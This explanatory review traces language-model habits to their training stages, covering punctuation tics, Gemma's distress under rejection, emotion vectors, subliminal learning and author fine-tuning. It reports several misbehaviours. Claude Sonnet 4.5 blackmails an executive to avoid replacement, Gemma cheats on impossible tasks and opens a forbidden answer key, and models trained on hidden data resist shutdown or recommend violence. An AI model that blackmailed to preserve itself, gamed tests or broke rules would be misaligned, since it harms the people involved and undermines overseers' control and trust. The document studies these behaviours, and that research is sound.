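Pretraining text seems to supply the material for these habits without determining how often they appear. Before later training, the Llama models used few em dashes and almost never wrote "nuanced". But the genres in pretraining text may still matter. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) studies the figure of speech in which a writer denies one description to assert a stronger one, as in an advertisement that says a mattress isn't a purchase, it's an investment. The paper attributes models' overuse of it partly to the mass of advertising and motivational writing on the web and partly to preference training. It acknowledges that this is an inference from Juzek and Ward's work on single words, because it has no comparison between base and finished models. If the paper is right, later training may have made models write like a genre already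 in their pretraining data, and removing that genre from the data would weaken the habit.

The evidence that human raters' preferences explain these habits is mixed. Altman's remark supports this explanation for em dashes, but the experiments on words found a slight preference at most. The OLMo and Tülu data also showed that the rater is often another language model. Training can exploit a model's preferences, which can be narrower than those of a group of people who disagree with one another.

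*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) provides a small controlled comparison of reward schemes, which the goblin case lacks. It started from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, which scored 11.51 on a measure of repeated phrases. Training the model directly on scores from a model judge raised this to 13.58, and the resulting version also inserted strings of meaningless symbols into its stories, once in the middle of a sentence. A different scheme, which compared outputs in pairs and introduced the judging criteria in stages, lowered the repetition score to 7.52. The two schemes differed in more than one respect, but both started from the same model, so the way it was rewarded must account for most of the difference.

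A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up a habit from them, however that habit began, as with flattery in OLMo 3. This makes other models' outputs hard to rule out as a source, so a habit shared by two companies' models is weak evidence that both companies made the same training choice.

Recycling could also make comparisons between base and finished models less reliable, and much of this research depends on them. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports that em dashes have become more frequent in medRxiv, a collection of medical preprints, since language models came into wide use. Base models will learn from such text as it enters new pretraining collections. A future base model might use "delve" and em dashes as freely as today's chatbots. Comparing the training stages would then trace the habit to pretraining, even if it first came from the ratings or rewards used to train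 an earlier model. To avoid this mistake, researchers would need base models trained only on text from before late 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

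## Expressions of distress in Gemma models

Comparing base models with finished ones can help trace emotional behaviour as well as punctuation. In 2025, the press reported that Google's Gemini assistant had called itself a failure when it could not solve tasks and had sometimes deleted the project it was working on. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, reproduced such outbursts in Gemini and in Gemma, a family of Google models with public parameters. They then looked for the training phase in which the outbursts arise.

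### Repeated rejection

The researchers gave nine models tasks and rejected every answer. One puzzle was to make 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 along the way. This is impossible, but the researchers told the models that a solution existed. Other conversations began with simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, or with requests that real users had sent to ChatGPT. Most rejections were neutral ("No, that's not right. Try again."), but some were insulting or sarcastic. Each model produced 4,000 responses, in conversations of three to eight turns.

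A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, picked out the most negative quotation in each response and rated it from 0 to 10. A phrase like "I am confused" scores 1 or 2, and "I am going insane" scores 5 or 6. Soligo and colleagues counted any response that scored 5 or more as highly frustrated. To check the judge's reliability, they had GPT-5-mini rescore 260 responses, and 78% of its ratings were within one point of Claude's.

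Across all conditions, an average of 35% of responses from Gemma 3 27B Instruct were highly frustrated. This rose to over 70% by the last turn of the eight-turn puzzles, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. One response that scored 6 included the sentence "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." At the top of the scale, the text broke down into capital letters and long rows of sad faces. Phi-4-multimodal, a small Microsoft model, also produced highly frustrated responses in an earlier test with different puzzles and a different judge. By the fifth turn, they made up 20.3% of its responses, compared with 34.2% of Gemma's.

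Failing at the puzzle was not enough to produce distress. When the user replied "Okay" or "Go on" instead of rejecting the answer, the average score on the impossible puzzles stayed at about 1.7. The model's earlier replies also contributed to the distress. When the researchers hid them but kept the rejections, about 14% of puzzle responses at the fifth turn were highly frustrated, compared with about 80% in the full conversation. There may therefore be two habits to trace, expressing frustration when a user rejects an answer and continuing in a distressed tone, which may have different sources.

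### Base and finished models

Base models have not been trained to chat, so Soligo and colleagues began the replies for them. They took 20 highly frustrated Gemma responses, cut each one short and had Claude paraphrase what remained. Some cuts came after 20 tokens, before any emotion appeared, and others at the first emotional phrase. The base and finished versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 3 then each wrote 50 continuations of every opening.

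The three base models behaved much alike. On the puzzles, none had an average score above 1.5. On the ordinary questions, 14% of continuations from OLMo's base model were highly frustrated, compared with 8% for Gemma's and 5% for Qwen's. The finished versions differed much more, because post-training raised frustration in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. From the neutral openings, the finished Gemma model became highly frustrated in 6% of continuations, up from 2% for its base model, compared with 0% for the finished Qwen and OLMo models.

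The rise from 2% to 6% is based on only ten puzzle conversations. The earlier turns of those conversations were also still in the finished Gemma model's words, which may have made it more likely to continue in the same way. But the families diverged in the same directions in every condition, so the finding doesn't depend on that one comparison.

The experiment traces the difference between the families to post-training but can't identify which part of post-training causes it. Google has not published Gemma's post-training data, its rewards or any checkpoints between the base and finished models. The cause could be example responses full of apologies, preference pairs in which the more contrite response won, or a reward for deference. Grosse and colleagues searched pretraining text for the sources of the shutdown plea, but outsiders can't search Gemma's data in the same way.

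The experiment also does not rule out a contribution from pretraining. All three base models sometimes wrote distressed text, so Gemma probably learned to write it in pretraining, and later training made it more common. Gemma's base model might also react differently from OLMo's to the same post-training. Researchers could test this by training Gemma's public base model on OLMo 3's public post-training data. If the resulting model did not express distress when its answers were rejected, that would strengthen the evidence that Google's post-training data or rewards caused the distress.

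### Four attempts at a repair

Soligo and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour. They added reassuring remarks to prompts containing impossible puzzles, kept only Gemma's responses that scored 0 or 1, and then deleted the remarks. They paired 280 of these calm responses with frustrated responses to the same puzzles. One pass of direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the pairs cut the rate of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement extended to ordinary questions, although the training pairs contained only puzzles. Scores on tests of maths, science and emotional understanding did not fall.

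Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 650 calm responses did not reduce the distress, and a variant in which the model played an enthusiastic teacher slightly increased it. Longer responses may be one reason. On one set of puzzles, the average response grew from 447 words to 836 after ordinary SFT and to 1,074 after the teacher variant, but stayed at 433 after DPO. The judge scores only the worst moment in a response, so a longer response has more chances to score highly. If every 100 words had a 5% chance of containing a highly frustrated phrase, a 447-word response would contain at least one about 20% of the time and a 1,074-word response about 42% of the time, with no change in tone.

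The calm responses also expressed some distress. One that scored 0 includes "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase." SFT trains the model to reproduce that sentence, whereas in DPO an apology that appears in both the preferred and rejected responses mostly cancels out.

In a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, Shah extended the rejections to 20 turns and told Gemma that it could write a command to delete itself if it became too frustrated. Gemma wrote the command in 49% of conversations about maths puzzles and 36% of those that began with ordinary requests, but almost never when the user accepted its answers. The offer may have suggested this response by mentioning frustration. Rewriting Gemma's earlier replies to make them calm helped at first, but high frustration returned within five to seven further rejections.

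Shah then used consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way with and without some source of pressure. Shah took conversations in which Gemma had become frustrated and replaced each frustrated reply with a calm one. Most of the calm replies were Gemma's own answers to the same question without the rejections. Consistency training is a form of SFT, so its success suggests that the earlier SFT failed because of its data or settings, not because training on calm replies can't work.

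In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma on its own correct solutions to school maths problems and on examples of finding and fixing a planted error. They had the solutions narrated in a calm tone, but a neutral tone worked about as well.

| Method | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (Soligo and colleagues) | 280 pairs of calm and frustrated puzzle responses | Highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3% |
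| SFT (Soligo and colleagues) | 650 calm puzzle responses, 500 ordinary responses | No reduction |
| Consistency training (Shah) | 1,868 calm replies to repeated rejection | Highly frustrated responses at turn 20 fell from 62% and 89%, on two sets of prompts, to 0% |
| SFT (Jhaveri and colleagues) | 6,000 narrated maths solutions, 1,500 corrections of planted errors | The rise in frustration under rejection shrank by 1.78 points on the 10-point scale |

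### Why a repair does not identify the source

Three of these four repairs worked, and they used very different data. Their success doesn't show what went wrong in the original training, because nobody removed or changed any of the data that produced the habit. The DPO result, for example, doesn't establish that Gemma had seen too few comparisons of calm and frustrated responses, and the result from Jhaveri and colleagues doesn't establish that it had seen too few worked maths problems.

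The mathematics of DPO leads to the same conclusion. Its gradient depends on the preference pairs, the model's current parameters and the reference model (here, the same Gemma model before the repair), but not on how those parameters were learned. Two models with identical parameters would change in the same way when trained on the 280 pairs, even if one had learned distress from example responses and the other from a reward for contrition. To tell those histories apart, researchers would have to change the original training and run it again. Xiao and Aranguri could do this for harmful compliance because OLMo 2's preference data are public.

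The DPO repair also left part of the behaviour in place. When Soligo and colleagues gave the repaired model the beginning of an extremely distressed response, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated, about as many as for the base model. The training seems to have made Gemma much less likely to become distressed without making it good at recovering. Shah's repaired model also refused 87% of harmful requests in one test, up from 49% before the repair, so the training may have strengthened the model's usual assistant manner in general.

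Dhoot and Shah put Google's next release, Gemma 4, through the same rejections. Its frustration still rose from turn to turn, but it stayed far below Gemma 3's, and the model never used the command to delete itself. When they replaced its first six replies with frustrated ones, its next replies were calm again, whereas Gemma 3 had continued in the frustrated tone. Gemma 4's written reasoning before each reply stayed dispassionate while the replies became more frustrated, though the margins of error were wide. Dhoot and Shah found no clear reason for the change from Gemma 3. Google may have targeted the behaviour, or the drop may be a side effect of other changes.

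### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The judge in the Gemma experiments scored only wording. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), published in April, looks instead at activations inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories in which a character experiences each one. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, gives the details of the procedure. The stories covered 100 topics, with 12 stories for each emotion and topic, and the instructions forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards. The vector for emotion $e$ is

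$$v_e = P\,\big(\bar a_e - \bar a_{\text{others}}\big),$$

where $\bar a_e$ is the average for that emotion's stories and $\bar a_{\text{others}}$ is the average for the stories about the other emotions. $P$ removes the directions in which activations vary most across neutral dialogues, so that ordinary variation in conversation has less effect on the result.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol and asked for advice, and the researchers changed only the dose. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, activation increased along the "afraid" vector and decreased along the "calm" vector, before the model had written anything.

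Steering with the vectors also changed the model's behaviour. In a simulated office, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, it used blackmail in 22% of trials. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, steering with the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and a similar intervention raised the rate of cheating on impossible programming tasks from 5% to 70%. In some cases, the model cheated while reasoning calmly and methodically, with no sign of emotion in the text. Searching the training data for distressed wording might therefore miss the sources of behaviour linked to this vector.

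Anthropic also compared the model before and after post-training. The vectors were largely in place after pretraining, but post-training increased activation for "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and decreased it for "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". As in the Gemma study, the comparison doesn't identify which examples or rewards caused these changes.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, made a finer comparison using OLMo 2 32B, which has public checkpoints from each training stage. They built a direction for valence (the difference between good and bad states) from short passages about states such as contentment and dread. The model wrote about visits to two imaginary zones with meaningless names, and the researchers steered its activations along this direction for only one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it wanted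 to continue in. Even with the text held fixed, stored activations from the steered passages affected the choice, and positive steering made the model favour the steered zone.

This effect was nearly absent in the base model, small after SFT and close to its final size after DPO. The valence direction hardly changed between stages, so DPO seems to have connected an existing representation to the model's choices. But the effect of the visible text on the choice also grew during post-training and was near its final size after DPO, so the training may simply have taught the model to answer questions in line with the earlier conversation, whether or not it concerned good and bad states. Berg and Kaiser did not trace the change to particular preference pairs, although the data are public.

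### Emotion vectors as attribution targets

An emotion vector could replace the trait direction in the methods for tracing flattery and malice. In Concept Influence, the method of Kowal and colleagues, $\phi$ would then be the activation along the "desperate" vector. A cheaper score for preference data would adapt the method of Xiao and Aranguri, with the emotion vector in place of their behaviour-change vector:

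$$s_e(d) = \cos\!\big(v_e,\ \bar a(p_d, r_d^+) - \bar a(p_d, r_d^-)\big).$$

A pair with a calm preferred response and an exasperated rejected one should have a negative score for "exasperated". Ranking OLMo's pairs from the most negative upwards would identify those that may explain why the model stays so steady when its answers are rejected. Removing these pairs and repeating the DPO stage would test whether they contribute to that steadiness. Nobody appears to have published this kind of attribution with an emotion vector.

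Such a ranking could easily go wrong because the vectors come from stories about characters. The top of the list might contain fiction and condolence letters that have little to do with how an assistant responds to criticism. Anthropic also found that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. If Claude writes about a frightened sailor, the "afraid" vector temporarily represents the sailor's fear. A vector built from Gemma's own frustrated and calm replies to the same puzzles would be closer to the behaviour being studied.

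### Whether to call the behaviour emotional

Anthropic argues that emotional vocabulary is useful because a word such as "desperate" refers to a pattern of activation that can be measured and has measurable effects, and that people who refuse to use such words may overlook important behaviour. Anthropic doesn't conclude that the model feels anything. Jhaveri and colleagues make a similar case for Gemma 3. The model broke rules in 65% of trials after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies, mostly because it opened a forbidden answer key more often. Frustration and desperation measured from its activations predicted this rule-breaking, but the judge's score for the wording did not. However, steering Gemma towards desperation changed the rate no more than steering in a random direction. The steering was weak, so this is only slight evidence against a causal role.

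Barenholtz shows that simple word associations can reproduce much of the evidence. He represented each story by the average of fixed word vectors, which capture which words tend to appear near each other but ignore their order. He tested this on 12 emotions, using new stories written under the same rules. A story about a given emotion scored higher for that emotion than a story about another emotion between 84% and 88% of the time. Reading an emotion from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary. Barenholtz notes that this argument doesn't apply to the steering experiments. The response to a dangerous dose of Tylenol would also be hard to explain with word averages.

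Jhaveri and colleagues raise another objection in order to answer it, that developers shape a model and its apparent signs of emotion in the same training process and so can create or remove the signs at will. The success of DPO with 280 preference pairs seems to support this. Soligo and colleagues reply that DPO restricted to layers 40 and above, out of 62, did little, while DPO on layers 30 to 35 alone worked nearly as well as training every layer. In the middle layers, signals associated with negative emotion words also weakened, even when the repaired model processed frustrated text written by the original model. The repair therefore changed more than the final choice of words, but Soligo and colleagues leave open whether the distress reflects coherent internal states, role-play or learned patterns of text.

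Berg and Kaiser's experiments complicate the idea that such a state belongs to the model. Steering the passages changed the model's choice by about as much when they described a visit by a person called Maya as when they described a visit by the model. The steering seems to have made the zone itself attractive or unattractive, rather than leaving a record of how the model had felt there.

In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) accepts that emotion representations affect behaviour but argues that an emotional character also requires a body to regulate, a history that accumulates and a stable sense of self. Gemma 3's frustration shows little sign of such a history. In the tests by Jhaveri and colleagues, the frustration fell almost to zero as soon as the user sent a neutral message, although the model's answers to a mood questionnaire remained more negative than before.

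## Traits learned from text that does not show them

Experiments with number sequences and old bird names show that a language model can learn a trait from text that doesn't resemble it. Anyone looking for the data behind Gemma's distress would probably start with distressed text, and might therefore miss the source.

### A preference for owls learned from numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model could acquire a preference by training on numbers that another model had written. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining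 lists without the instruction, and ask it for its favourite animal.

Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that in the owl experiment with GPT-4.1, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher. The comparison is needed because training on any list of numbers might shift a model's answers. Students of a malicious teacher sometimes recommended violence, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, according to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026). *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the effect, so their order mattered.

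### Why the starting model matters

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student were different models. Cloud and colleagues helped to explain why by proving that if the student starts from the teacher's original parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher (as summarised in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026).

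The argument is short if the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let both models start from $\theta_0$, and let a small amount of training on the trait move the teacher to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. For a given input, the matrix $J$ records how each output changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, and a training step of size $\alpha$ changes the student's parameters by $\alpha J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

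$$\Delta^\top(\alpha J^\top J\Delta) = \alpha\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If $\Delta$ came from a gradient step that strengthened a preference for owls, the student's step also strengthens it, whatever the input is about, unless the teacher's outputs on that input haven't changed.

Suppose a model's fondness for owls is $\theta_1$ and the numbers it writes depend on $\theta_1 + 2\theta_2$. Training raises the teacher's $\theta_1$ by 1, which raises its number output by 1. A student that starts with the same parameters and trains on the teacher's numbers with a step size of 0.1 changes by $(0.1, 0.2)$, so it becomes slightly fonder of owls. If a student starts with different parameters, its numbers might depend on $-\theta_1 + 2\theta_2$. Training it to raise its number output then changes it by $(-0.1,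 0.2)$, which makes it less fond of owls.

Small networks that classify handwritten digits show the same dependence on initial parameters. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a student learned only from extra outputs of the teacher that don't represent any digit. It then classified digits with 75% accuracy if it had started training from the teacher's initial parameters, and 9.5%, about chance, if it hadn't.

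The theorem covers one small training step, but real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports another digit experiment in which, on 78% of steps, the student's training gradient pointed partly in the direction that improves digit recognition. The average cosine between the gradient and that direction was only 0.0075, so the effect depends on a very weak alignment that recurs across steps.

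A trait can pass from teacher to student even when the two don't share starting parameters. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, and among those that passed, the probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% passed, with a median rise of 0.8 points. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives conditions under which transfer must happen but doesn't rule it out under others.

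### What the student learns

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment, because that teacher was given an instruction, not different parameters. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that covers it. They found that the instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that training on the numbers teaches the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the student's shift along its learned vector removed more than half of the effect.

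This account also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals. For four of them, including raccoons and frogs, adding the vector to a Qwen model never made it name the animal, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either.

The same researchers used vectors to steer teacher models towards styles and moods such as Shakespearean language, pirate talk, concision and happiness, then trained student models on the resulting number sequences, which contained no words. The students' prose moved towards the trait when the vector had a strong effect on the teacher's prose. Vectors for baby talk and Gen Z slang barely changed even the teacher's prose, and the students learned these vectors without learning to write in those styles.

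It is less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small added matrices. A setting called the rank determines the size of these matrices. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was weak at very low and very high ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as its training, but in 13.0% when the test used none. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

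Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a 160-million-parameter model while training every parameter, so Nief and colleagues' description of it as an artifact of LoRA is too strong as a general claim. The effect still looks fragile, and it usually takes tens of thousands of examples.

### A nineteenth-century voice learned from bird names

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that at least hints at the trait. In each example, the user asks for the name of a bird species, and the answer is one of 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since fallen out of use, such as "Arctic Yager". After this training, GPT-4.1 often answered as if it were living in the nineteenth century when asked unrelated questions, such as which diseases to worry about or which inventions would most change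 everyday life.

GPT-4.1's 1800s voice came from two parts of its training data. The model must have learned how people wrote and thought in the 1800s from pretraining text, since a bird's name has no sentence structure, opinions or narrative voice. The bird names presumably made that manner its default, even when nobody asked for it, because those names occur mostly in old books.

The effect was much weaker in open models. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained Qwen3-8B and a small Gemma model on 5,000 requests answered only with archaic names, and at most 4.9% of replies showed the persona. They also found that the same names could have a large effect when combined with other data, so an example's influence depends on the data that accompanies it.

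Their measurements also show that a period voice is hard to score. A language model judged which replies were nineteenth-century, and one of the researchers then read 220 of the Gemma replies that it had accepted. The researcher found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. Many of the others contained archaic fragments without a consistent voice. On a sample of 40, a stricter reader found a coherent persona in 27.5%, while the more lenient reader found one in 47.5%. Betley and colleagues used a similar judging prompt, but the audit didn't cover their GPT-4.1 replies.

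### What text matching and human readers miss

BM25 would give every number list a score of zero for the reply "owl", because the lists don't contain that word. For a reply about cholera in a Victorian voice, it would miss "Arctic Yager" and, if the search included pretraining data, return old medical books. The model may well have learned the voice from those books, but they don't explain why it began to use the voice after fine-tuning.

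Counting how often each number appears can detect a difference that word matching can't. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the teacher's lists with random draws that matched how often the teacher used each number. The new lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models. An investigator who compared the teacher's lists with a neutral teacher's might notice that the frequencies differed, but couldn't tell from the difference that the trait was a love of owls.

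A person reading the lists would be no more likely to guess the connection to owls. An ornithologist would recognise the bird names as old, but would hardly expect them to change a model's views on medicine. Both datasets at least look odd. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for datasets that read like ordinary training data but still cause unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. The search found 6,575 of them. On a test with 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a behaviour in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model reached 86%. The search favoured datasets with unexpected effects, so people may do better on ordinary data, but reading a dataset is not by itself a reliable way to predict its effects.

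### What trait directions can detect

The vector filter measures how much of a trait a text contains. It may work on the bird names, because an archaic name is itself a sign of the period, but there is much less reason to expect a list of numbers to score highly for "owl".

A small change to the question might make the method work. Blank and colleagues found that adding a trait's vector to a model made it better at predicting numbers from a teacher with that trait, provided that the vector and the numbers came from the same model. One can therefore ask how much the trait raises the probability of a training response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

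$$\log p(y \mid s, x) - \log p(y \mid x),$$

where $s$ is an instruction to have the trait. Ye and colleagues describe a method that uses this score to select training examples with a hidden effect. Aden-Ali (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, reports that data selected by a related method had its effect even on models with other architectures. Ye and colleagues found that such methods worked better for simple preferences than for open-ended behaviour, which is a bad sign for tracing a writer's voice.

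All these scores require the investigator to name the trait first. Egan and colleagues avoid this by comparing changes in parameters. They fine-tune one model separately on several datasets from the same teacher, average the changes, and give less weight to directions in which the changes differ between datasets. The resulting direction should reflect whatever the teacher adds to everything it writes. In a Qwen model trained on seven kinds of task, the method recovered the teacher's favourite animal, and exaggerating the direction made the model mention the animal in unrelated replies. The method can reveal an unknown trait, but it doesn't rank the examples, and the investigator must already know that the datasets came from one teacher.

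### Gradient methods on number sequences

Gradient methods don't need the training text to resemble the behaviour, and the theorem gives a reason to expect that they could work here. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using three open models with three animals each. They ranked the numbers with EK-FAC and with two simpler methods that compare the angles between gradients without a Hessian. They then divided each ranking into tenths, trained a new student on each tenth, and scored the difference between the students from the top and bottom tenths. A score of 1 means this difference is as large as the one between a student trained on all the data and the original model.

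When the researchers ranked individual tokens, EK-FAC scored between 0.25 and 1.30 in all nine cases. In the best case, a Qwen model and a preference for dogs, the top 10% of tokens had the same effect as the whole dataset. When they ranked whole lists, EK-FAC did no better than chance in three of the nine cases. The simpler methods had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings. The influential tokens seem thinly scattered over many lists, so averaging over a list hides their effect.

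For most animals, EK-FAC did worse at selecting tokens than a method based on divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. Earlier work had traced the effect to these tokens, but finding them requires those other teachers, which most investigators don't have. In some Llama and OLMo cases, the tokens that EK-FAC ranked as most opposed to the preference also produced it about as strongly as the top-ranked ones, and Weckbecker and colleagues can't explain why.

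EK-FAC's advantage over the simpler methods fits the finding in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) that correcting for curvature makes the vector a student learns much more accurate. EK-FAC also worked better when the query was a one-word answer, such as "dog", than when it was a longer reply that mentioned the animal. This result matters more for style, because no single word can stand for a narrative voice.

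Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They generated uniformly random numbers and used gradients to estimate how much each one would push a small Llama model towards naming the elephant. They then trained the model on the same lists but ignored the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants. The model named the elephant in 80% of its answers, up from 17% before training, while ignoring numbers chosen at random made almost no difference. The estimates therefore captured real effects on training, even though they did not use a Hessian. But different numbers worked for different models, and even for versions of one model that had started from different random parameters, so a reader could not learn to recognise a fixed list of "elephant numbers".

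Published attribution tests on the bird names are hard to find, although the names would suit a study of style. Audubon's book also contains 171 names that are still in use, so a training set could mix archaic names like "Swallow-tailed Hawk" with current ones like "Sharp-shinned Hawk". Both kinds would share the same topic and format, and a good method should rank the archaic names higher for a reply in a nineteenth-century voice. The obstacle is that GPT-4.1, which shows the effect clearly, doesn't have public parameters, so outsiders can't compute its gradients.

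## Models fine-tuned on a single author's books

A novelist's complete works, unlike a list of archaic bird names, contain the style that a model fine-tuned on them may adopt. The experimenter knows exactly which books were used and can compare the model's prose with and without fine-tuning on them. But a large model's pretraining data probably already included the same novels, or reviews and imitations of them, so fine-tuning may either teach the style or bring out what the model learned in pretraining.

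### Fifty authors and 28 human imitators

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares language models with 28 trained writers, nearly all from Master of Fine Arts programmes such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. Each piece imitated one of 50 authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie, Margaret Atwood, Junot Díaz and Virginia Woolf, in up to 450 words. The writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of a real passage, then wrote a new version of that passage. Three writers imitated each author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, received the same instructions.

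The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage that the imitators had to recreate. Each copy learned to turn summaries of passages back into the author's prose.

Readers then compared a human excerpt with a machine excerpt without knowing which was which. The 28 writers served as expert readers, though never of their own work, alongside 516 college-educated general readers. When judging style, readers also saw the original passage. Both excerpts covered the same content, which avoids much of the confusion between style and topic in the Gutenberg experiments. Readers chose the machine's excerpt in the following percentages of comparisons:

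| Model | Style, experts | Style, general readers | Quality, experts | Quality, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 16.7 | 45.5 | 19.3 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 32.0 | 52.5 | 19.3 | 62.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 38.0 | 54.1 | 43.3 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 74.1 | 80.3 | 57.8 | 69.9 |

The paper's headline figure for experts' judgments of style after fine-tuning is an odds ratio of 8.16, which is easy to misread. Experts chose the machine 74.1% of the time, so the odds were about 2.9 to 1. The published ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine by the odds of choosing the human, which squares the number:

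$$\frac{0.741/0.259}{0.259/0.741} \approx 8.2.$$

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, decided each comparison by majority vote, with 131 general readers. Experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of cases when the model was prompted, but the machine's excerpt in 62% after fine-tuning. The design, the 28 writers and the numbers of excerpts match those of the first paper, so this is probably a second analysis of the same writing, not a replication. The comparisons excluded the imitated authors' own passages because readers might have known them or found them online. The fine-tuned models therefore beat human imitators, but the study doesn't show that they equalled Atwood or Rushdie.

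The fine-tuned models also had some advantages in the contest. On average, fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as the prompt with its 20 sample passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues also had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical slips in the fine-tuned models' excerpts before anyone judged them. These edits may explain some of the gain in quality, though probably less of the gain in style.

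### Why more text did not help

The fine-tuning sets ranged from 0.89 million tokens for Tony Tulathimutte, who had published two books, to 10.9 million for Orhan Pamuk. Their size did not predict how often the models won comparisons on style or quality. The models' win rate in style comparisons rose by only 0.9 percentage points with each additional million tokens, and size explained 1.5% of the variation between authors. For quality, the figures were 0.3 points and 0.3%. The rank correlations between size and win rate were −0.04 for style and 0.05 for quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that capturing a voice depends more on how consistent the author's style is than on the amount of text.

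The evidence is too weak to establish that. The 95% confidence interval for style runs from a fall of 1.9 points per million tokens to a rise of 3.7. Across the full range of sizes, this allows for anything from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 37. Each author's result also rests on a single machine-written excerpt, so an unrepresentative one can change it a great deal. The token counts probably include repeated passes through the same books, since two books of ordinary length don't contain 0.89 million tokens. GPT-4o trained on most authors' books three times, but only once on those by Atwood, Rushdie, Kazuo Ishiguro and Haruki Murakami.

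Even if the size of the fine-tuning set makes no difference, fine-tuning may still teach the style, since two books may be enough. Stropkay and colleagues' small models learned to tell their authors apart from well under a million tokens each, with no pretraining. Alternatively, the model may have already learned the style in pretraining, and a small sample might be enough to bring it out. In that case, the author's presence in the pretraining data would matter more than the size of the fine-tuning set, so it would be more useful to compare the win rates with how widely each author's work circulates online.

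Tulathimutte was the only author for whom the model won fewer than half of the style comparisons, at 18%. In an interview in the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon attributes this to the small amount of text and to Tulathimutte's transgressive humour and abrupt changes of tone. The first explanation fits poorly with the finding that the amount of text did not matter.

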